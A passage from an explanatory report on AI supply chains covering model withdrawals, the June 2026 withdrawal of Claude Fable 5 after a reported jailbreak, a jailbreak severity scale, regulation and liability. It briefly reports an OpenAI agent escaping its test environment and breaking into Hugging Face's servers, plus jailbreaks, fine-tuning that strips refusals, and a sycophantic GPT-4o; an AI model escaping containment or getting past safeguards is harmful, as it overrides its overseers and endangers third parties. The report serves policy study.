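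Deployers who had pinned one of GPT-4o's dated versions from 2024 kept a model that predated the update. OpenAI also offered `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which pointed to whichever version ChatGPT currently used, so deployers who chose it got new behaviour without asking for it. OpenAI scheduled `chatgpt-4o-latest` to end in February 2026 but planned to keep the dated versions for almost another year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one critic saw users' campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of a fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Other users may have preferred its writing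 or built their work around it. In either case, users' objections to a withdrawal do not prove that the old version was safe.

### The teddy bear that talked about matches

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy that used GPT-4o. In the group's tests, the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sexual topics. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its products off sale for a safety review. About a week later, FoloToy put Kumma back on sale and said it had strengthened the safeguards. According to press reports at the time, the toy's control page now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models.

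OpenAI suspended only FoloToy's access, which suits a fault in one product. But OpenAI could not retrieve bears that had already been sold, and a suspended toy maker can often switch to another company's model. Only FoloToy could stop selling the toy and contact the shops and families that had bought one. The two companies needed to act together, much as a drug's manufacturer and its seller do in a recall.

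Neither company had publicly identified the problem before an outside group tested the toy. FoloToy had apparently not tested it well enough for long conversations with children, and a developer that looks mainly for weapons and cyberattacks could easily miss a problem with a teddy bear. When the toy quickly returned to sale, the public had only FoloToy's word that the new safeguards worked. A contract could require a deployer suspended over a danger to children to show the developer its new test results before it regains access.

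### The Pentagon's fear of an off switch

A customer may worry more that a developer will stop a model at the wrong moment than that it will fail to stop one. This concern became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI* that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the US.

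When the talks failed, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred the military from using its models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In court papers in March 2026, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, before or during a military operation if the company believed the military was crossing its limits. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch in the military's systems and that its staff could not log in to them. Installing a new version would require the approval of the government and its cloud host.

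Anthropic's description is plausible because it resembles the arrangement on Bedrock. A developer in that position can still refuse to supply the next version or decline to renew the contract. Behaviour the developer builds in before delivery is harder to rule out. The military can test a new version before installing it, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. An officer might also struggle to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary refusal the model learned in training.

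The fear has more basis for customers who use Claude directly from Anthropic, because Anthropic can cut them off and its terms allow this in several situations. Governments can also use this power. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic quickly ended a global telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model after a request from the US government. A foreign hospital might therefore worry as much about the US government as about Anthropic.

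The Pentagon's preferred arrangement has a safety drawback. If outsiders can't stop the military's copy of a model, they can't correct a dangerous fault in it either. Anthropic could warn the military and offer a replacement, but the military would have to decide whether to switch, as Roche decides on recalls of Elevidys in Japan. A contract could give such a customer sole control over installing and removing versions, require the developer to report serious faults within a few days, and set a minimum period of continued supply if the two have a dispute. It would not settle what the customer may use the model for, which was the original disagreement.

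### Why nobody can recall open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because developers largely cannot enforce these restrictions on them. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can share them. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, but other people had already saved the model and soon uploaded it there again.

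A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but people who want the old one for harmful purposes have no reason to switch, and they may be able to undo the new version's safety improvements. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes remove a model's trained refusals. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publishing them. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's weights leak, and attackers use the leaked model to find ways past another developer's safeguards. Developers therefore need to protect the weights to remain able to withdraw a model.

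Law or contract can still place useful duties on the companies around an open model:

| Company | What it could have to do | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Test for severe dangers before release, warn known users about faults, and stop offering a dangerous version | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Model-sharing platform | Remove the files and identical copies, and display a warning | Altered copies and other websites |
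| Cloud host that offers the model | Withdraw it from its own platform | Copies that customers run themselves |
| Company that rents out machines | Suspend customers whom it finds using the model for serious harm | Private computers, and misuse it cannot see |
| Deployer | Keep a way to switch off its copy, and act on warnings | Other deployers' products |

These duties would work fairly well for accidental faults. If an open model often copied doses wrongly, most companies using it to summarise medical notes would want to know and would stop using it. The duties would do little against someone who wanted a model without safeguards. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, the publisher's decision whether to release the model matters far more than anything it can do afterwards, and it should make that decision knowing that release cannot be reversed.

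### What regulators can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

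Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But in an emergency, a dialogue followed by a formal request might take too long to prevent the harm.

The article also covers only the developer. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have to get AWS to remove the copies on Bedrock, so the request would be only as effective as Anthropic's contract with AWS. The Act separately lets national authorities order corrective action, withdrawal or recall for a product such as the notes tool if it presents a risk. An authority could therefore stop one tool without affecting other users of the same model.

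The United States has no comparable general power. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5, although Congress did not design those controls for recalling faulty products. California's SB 53 does not allow a state agency to order a withdrawal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any covered model under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, which the developer cannot switch off. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model. Article 93 does not cover these operators.

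## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it because the US government objected to a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also hosts its models in the cloud. Amazon told Anthropic about the weakness, but its chief executive also told the government. Anthropic and the government then disagreed about how serious the weakness was and what Anthropic should do.

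### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5. For everyone else, Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards to block dangerous uses.

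Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also told the government several times when it planned to release the model, and the government did not object, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

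| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By June 11 | Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| June 12, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control order |
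| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 14–16 | Anthropic's technical staff hold talks in Washington, which end without agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |
| By July 5 | Fable 5 is available on Amazon Bedrock again |

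The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

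If the notes company had moved to Fable 5 that week, it would have lost the model on a Friday evening. It could have switched to Opus 4.8, but would have had to retest its tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their validation procedures and their promises to customers before such a switch. It also warns that some products adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on a withdrawn model without having chosen it.

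### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

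Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, agreed after Anthropic showed her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had obtained help that defenders need every day, and that Anthropic could not remove that help without making the model worse at fixing software. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

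Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Neither the NSA nor the administration appears to have published its reasoning.

The public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Its comparison with weaker models shows that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker little that was new. But the vulnerabilities were fairly simple, so the weaker models' success with them doesn't show what the jailbreak could have done with a harder target. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. This claim is more important, but harder for outsiders to check.

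### Who told the government, and how Anthropic responded

Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to contact Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

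Accounts of Friday also differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no warning of a national security concern before the 90-minute demand, but an official told Axios that talks had begun early that morning. Even if the 1 pm call was the first, officials could have spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic, because the order arrived more than four hours later.

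The two sides agree that Amodei considered the jailbreak narrow and did not withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had tried to fix the problem or paused access, "rather than dismissing" it. Anthropic had not ignored the finding, because it had reviewed it, but it is less clear whether the company could have satisfied the officials. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts think no developer can currently build those.

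The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had obtained Mythos, but the evidence was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject with the company.

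### Whether the order was lawful

According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. The order might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The controls lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on them.

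Some critics of the order still wanted the government to have such a power. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving the models. An administration official told Axios that future models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. One person familiar with the events called this a "de-facto licensing regime", though developers, unlike drug companies seeking a licence, apparently could not find out in advance what evidence the government would require.

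### What Anthropic changed

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

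A persistent attacker may still get past the classifier, but Anthropic expects that whatever gets through would not be detailed enough to help in an attack. It also relies on its 30-day retention rule to find and study repeated attempts.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that routine programming is the daily work of people who protect software, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use other models. She also expects American developers to make their own safeguards stricter so that the government does not single them out.

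At least two other companies' models had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the organisation's tests in July, but that FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The tests took place after Anthropic added the new classifier, so they cannot settle the argument about the June version.

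Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before general release. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

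Early access alone might not prevent another dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The promise to share findings with the government addresses more of what went wrong, but Anthropic committed only to act "quickly", without a deadline. It made no similar promise to cloud hosts or deployers.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

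| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools can do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need less effort, and less skill with AI models, to use it |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The assessor adds the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the model revealed one exceptionally dangerous vulnerability or the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

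Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic would presumably rate Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0. Officials who believed the jailbreak unlocked abilities that other models lacked would give it a higher capability score and reach a different level. The two sides would therefore still have disagreed under the scale, but only about whether the jailbreak unlocked such abilities, which an outside tester could investigate.

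Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools also creates a problem when safeguards are weak across the industry. If attackers can easily jailbreak a rival's model, a similar jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little to what they can already do, so it gets a low rating. Each developer could then cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to delay its own fixes, although blocking one model would achieve little while attackers could use another.

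The draft also has practical gaps. It covers only cyberattacks, so it could not be used to rate a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon. Anthropic does not specify who settles disagreements between a company and a government over a score. It promises immediate action on the most severe jailbreaks but, unlike a drug safety agreement, sets no deadlines for the rest.

Software security already has a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI developers have reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years ago. But a shared score is useful only if findings reach someone who will act on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls on developers to give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks.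 Anthropic has opened a reporting programme on HackerOne that covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The industry does not appear to have adopted a common scale yet. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a system modelled on CVSS. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of use, so it seems to build on the earlier draft.

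### How a safety agreement might have changed the events

Amazon and Anthropic already had ways to share a finding like this. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and Amazon did tell Anthropic about the jailbreak. Their private contracts may contain more detailed rules, but suppose they had also signed an agreement modelled on the drug industry's, with these terms:

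- Amazon gives each jailbreak it reports a provisional severity rating.
- Anthropic replies in writing within 24 hours, with its own rating and test results.
- If the ratings differ, an independent tester decides within 48 hours. Until then the higher rating applies, and a rating of medium or above requires a temporary restriction.
- Amazon may go to the government at any time, but must tell Anthropic the same day and give officials Anthropic's reply.

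The exact time of Amazon's report is not public. If Amazon had reported the jailbreak at noon on June 10 and rated it medium, Anthropic's reply would have been due at noon on June 11. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models by the evening of June 12, so it could probably have met that deadline. Officials would then have received the objection along with the warning, before anyone threatened an order.

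The temporary restriction might have made the biggest difference. Anthropic could have sent more security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while the tester examined the jailbreak. This would have inconvenienced programmers for a few days, but hospitals and most other customers would have kept Fable 5. It might have been enough if Sacks is right that officials would have accepted a fix, but it would have failed if they wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak.

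The notice rule would also have given Anthropic more time. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Anthropic's source says the first warning came at 1 pm on Friday. Anthropic could have contacted officials and prepared a restriction before the 90-minute deadline began if Amazon had told it on Thursday night. The two-business-day limit for a similar warning in Roche's Elevidys contract would have been far too long here.

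Amazon should not need Anthropic's permission to speak to the government. A developer could use a permission requirement to hide a dangerous flaw, and a host may have legal duties that no contract can remove. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic when it gave a warning that could have cost Anthropic a great deal of business, and an agreement should not make such warnings harder to give.

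Other parts of the episode would probably have happened anyway. The independent tester would have had until noon on June 13 to decide, but the government acted before then. Amazon's contract would not have bound the other companies that called officials. An agreement about jailbreaks also would not have repaired the distrust over who had access to Mythos, or allowed Anthropic to check its users' nationality once the order arrived. Only a law could have required officials to explain their evidence or give Anthropic more than 90 minutes to respond.

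## How rules and liability for one company change the other's safety effort

A rule that binds only one company can change how much safety work the others do. If the law makes the notes company responsible for selling a safe product, Anthropic may decide it can do less. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can have a similar effect. Companies can shift its cost between themselves by contract.

### A game between a developer and a deployer

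Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study these reactions with a mathematical model, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences has since published. The main version has one developer and one deployer, which adapts the developer's model for a particular market. They move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
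2. The developer decides how much performance and safety to build into the model.
3. The deployer sees the result and decides how much of each to add.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its performance and safety, and the companies split it.

Each company pays for its own work, and doubling the size of an improvement quadruples its cost. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

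The first version of the preprint by Laufer and colleagues includes a simpler game about safety alone. Let D be the level of safety the developer reaches and F the safety of the finished product. If the companies split revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

Developer's profit = F ÷ 2 − D²

Deployer's profit = F ÷ 2 − (F − D)²

The deployer moves last, so we solve for its choice first. It adds safety until the marginal cost, 2 × (F − D), equals the half unit of revenue it earns from each extra unit of safety. It therefore adds 0.25, whatever the developer did. The developer can predict this, and maximizes its own profit by setting D to 0.25 as well. The product then has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

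Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.4. This rule lowers the product's safety, even though the product already exceeds 0.4. If the developer does nothing, the deployer can supply all 0.4 itself and still earn 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is better than walking away. The developer then gets 0.2 for no work, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. So it does nothing, and safety falls to 0.4 because the developer's contribution drops by 0.25 while the deployer's rises by only 0.15.

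Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing nothing, because the deployer would still add only 0.25. In this example, a minimum that applies only to the deployer backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one cannot backfire because any product on sale has to be safer than before.

The table compares several rules. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the others follow from their formulas.

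| Minimum for developer | Minimum for deployer | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. This takes a rule for both companies, so that each can rely on the other, because the deployer would break an informal promise. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. The developer would expect this and not make the extra effort.

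A high safety minimum for the deployer alone also produces a safe product here, but the developer does just enough safety work to keep the deployer from leaving the deal, and takes all the profit. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires in the model, although it reduces the developer's profit in this example.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split in which both companies get a share, some weak minimum safety standard for the deployer backfires. Letting the companies renegotiate the split after they learn of the rule does not prevent this. In 49,686 simulated games that included performance as well as safety, backfiring still occurred under each of three ways of bargaining. The proof for games with performance assumes that the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. That assumption fails if improving one makes the other much more expensive.

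### What the results depend on

The model contains no data about real companies, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure any existing law. Whether a rule for the notes company would backfire depends on how closely the market for its tool resembles the game.

Buyers in the game pay more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so even a weak minimum would help. Hospitals would probably pay to avoid wrong doses that their doctors keep noticing. They are less likely to pay to avoid a harm that occurs once in 2 million conversations, because they can't tell which products cause it, so a weak rule about such a harm is less likely to backfire.

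In the game, safety is also a single number, so the deployer can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. The notes company could catch wrong doses itself by comparing each one with the original record, but it could not replace Anthropic's tests for weapons knowledge. When a product is only as safe as its weaker part, the deployer cannot make up for a developer that does less, so the developer has less to gain from relying on the deployer.

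The deployer has to see what the developer did, too. In the numerical example, the developer gains from doing nothing only because the deployer notices the gap and fills it. If the deployer could not see the gap, it would go on adding 0.25, and the developer would have no reason to cut its own effort. The regulator also has to be able to measure safety. If it can check only whether the notes company has filed the right documents, the company may meet the minimum without making the tool any safer.

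Real developers sell the same model to many deployers. In an example from Laufer and colleagues with deployers in health care, law and finance, setting the same minimum safety level for each backfires in all three markets. A rule for medical tools alone might work differently. If Anthropic made Claude less safe in general, it could lose revenue from every other kind of customer. It could still cut work that matters only to medical customers, such as testing how accurately the model copies doses. A deployer might also switch to a competing developer, but Laufer and colleagues leave competition for future research.

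Finally, the deployer in the game can add safety but cannot remove it, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. A minimum safety standard for the developer alone would not prevent that.

The EU's rules could backfire in the case of a wrong dose. They mainly require developers to address systemic risks, while the notes company would have most of the duties for the tool's accuracy if the tool counted as high-risk. If regulators accepted less accuracy than such tools already achieve, Anthropic could leave more of the work to the notes company. A stricter standard would avoid this, but small companies might struggle to afford to meet it.

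### The case for making one company responsible

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For wrong doses, that is probably the notes company. It could add software that checks each dose, which should cost less than retraining a general-purpose model. It also knows which instructions and documents the model receives.

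Making one company responsible also makes accountability clearer. If two companies share a duty, each may leave the work to the other and blame it afterwards. An injured patient would have to find out which of them caused the error, although neither may want to reveal how its system works. With one responsible company, the patient knows whom to sue and the regulator knows whom to inspect. Drug law provides some of this clarity by keeping the authorisation holder responsible for work it has delegated.

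But the need for accountability does not settle which company should be held accountable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. They argue that AI developers should likewise remain responsible for downstream harm, even when someone else misuses the system. Their argument is most convincing for severe misuse, where a developer's safeguards protect against users it never deals with directly. It is weaker when the notes company's own software changed a dose.

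The main difficulty with choosing one company is that preventing some harms takes care from both. Suppose 100 wrong doses a year would reach patients if nobody took precautions, and each would cause $50,000 of harm. Anthropic could prevent 60% of the errors for $300,000, and the notes company could catch 80% of the rest for $200,000.

| Who takes precautions | Wrong doses that reach patients | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
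|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Anthropic | 40 | $2 million | $300,000 | $2.3 million |
| Notes company | 20 | $1 million | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Both | 8 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |

If only one company acts, the notes company is the better choice. But even after it acts, Anthropic can prevent another $600,000 of harm for $300,000. A rule that assigned responsibility only to the cheapest avoider would not account for this additional benefit.

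If the notes company had to pay for all the harm, it could in principle pay Anthropic $400,000 to do its part, and both would gain. This would work only if Anthropic were willing to negotiate and the notes company could check that Anthropic had done the work. Other harms need no deal because one party clearly has to act. For example, testing for weapons knowledge is the developer's job, and only the hospital can train its doctors to check summaries.

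### Who can be liable when someone is hurt

A court can hold both companies liable for one injury. In negligence cases, it asks whether each took reasonable care. According to Kierans and colleagues, US courts do not excuse a company just because its competitors are equally careless. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a notes company that could cheaply retest its tool after each update could not defend itself by showing that its competitors don't retest theirs.

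Kierans and colleagues add that this gives voluntary standards some legal force, because a court may use them to decide what was reasonable. Guidance such as the Berkeley profile could therefore matter in a lawsuit even though no regulator enforces it.

Two cases cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) show that responsibility can fall on either the company that uses software or the company that supplies it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for them. The same year, a US court considered a claim that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The court allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether it was true.

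Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and so can the maker of a defective part. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against Google and Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. She alleged that Google had supplied technology for the product and helped integrate it. The judge ruled that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if these allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

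The ruling gives developers some reason to care about what deployers build, but it only weakly supports suing developers in general, because Google's relationship with Character.AI was unusually close. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google and returned in 2024 under a deal that also licensed Character.AI's technology. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers could argue that it played no part in designing their products.

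The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer about components. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. If the notes tool gave a wrong dose because of a defect in Claude, an injured patient could claim from the notes company as manufacturer and from Anthropic as the maker of a defective component. Either company could have to pay the full amount, though the patient would receive it only once. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also takes on a manufacturer's liability.

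The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the court can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also ease the burden of proof if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult. The court may find it hard to decide whether sometimes copying a dose wrongly makes a general-purpose model defective, especially if the developer warned deployers to check. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring negligence claims, but abandoned it in early 2025.

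Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern products it both developed and deployed. In November 2025 two advocacy groups filed seven suits in California, some for wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 on grounds including negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of fault). These cases may decide what makes a chatbot defective, but not how a developer and a separate deployer should share the cost.

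California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns harm outside the supply chain. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls these practices a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from them. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

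OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The tugboat case suggests that this would be a poor defence to a negligence claim, although California's nuisance claim may depend on other questions. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain models during testing, when no deployer shares the work or the blame.

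### How contracts move the cost

When a court orders one company to pay damages, a contract may let that company recover some of the money from another. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. Developers often promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but their standard terms rarely offer the same protection for injury claims. Customers often have to indemnify the developer against claims that arise from the customers' products or from misuse.

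A *liability cap* limits what one company can recover from the other. Standard terms often set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the notes company pays a developer $120,000 a year, and a court orders it to pay an injured patient $3 million. Even if the notes company proved the developer broke their contract, it could recover only $120,000, or 4% of the loss. It might recover nothing, because developers usually do not promise in such terms that outputs will be accurate.

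A low cap reduces the developer's reason to prevent the injury, as the weak minimum did in the game. The notes company may not have $3 million. If it goes bankrupt, the patient bears the rest of the loss, and neither company has had to plan for the full cost of its mistakes.

Under the new EU directive, no contract can limit what a company owes the patient, so the patient could claim the whole $3 million from the developer. But the directive largely leaves the companies free to divide the cost between themselves. The developer could try to recover the money from the notes company if that company had agreed to cover claims about its product. The patient would be better protected than before, but the developer might still expect a solvent deployer to pay in the end.

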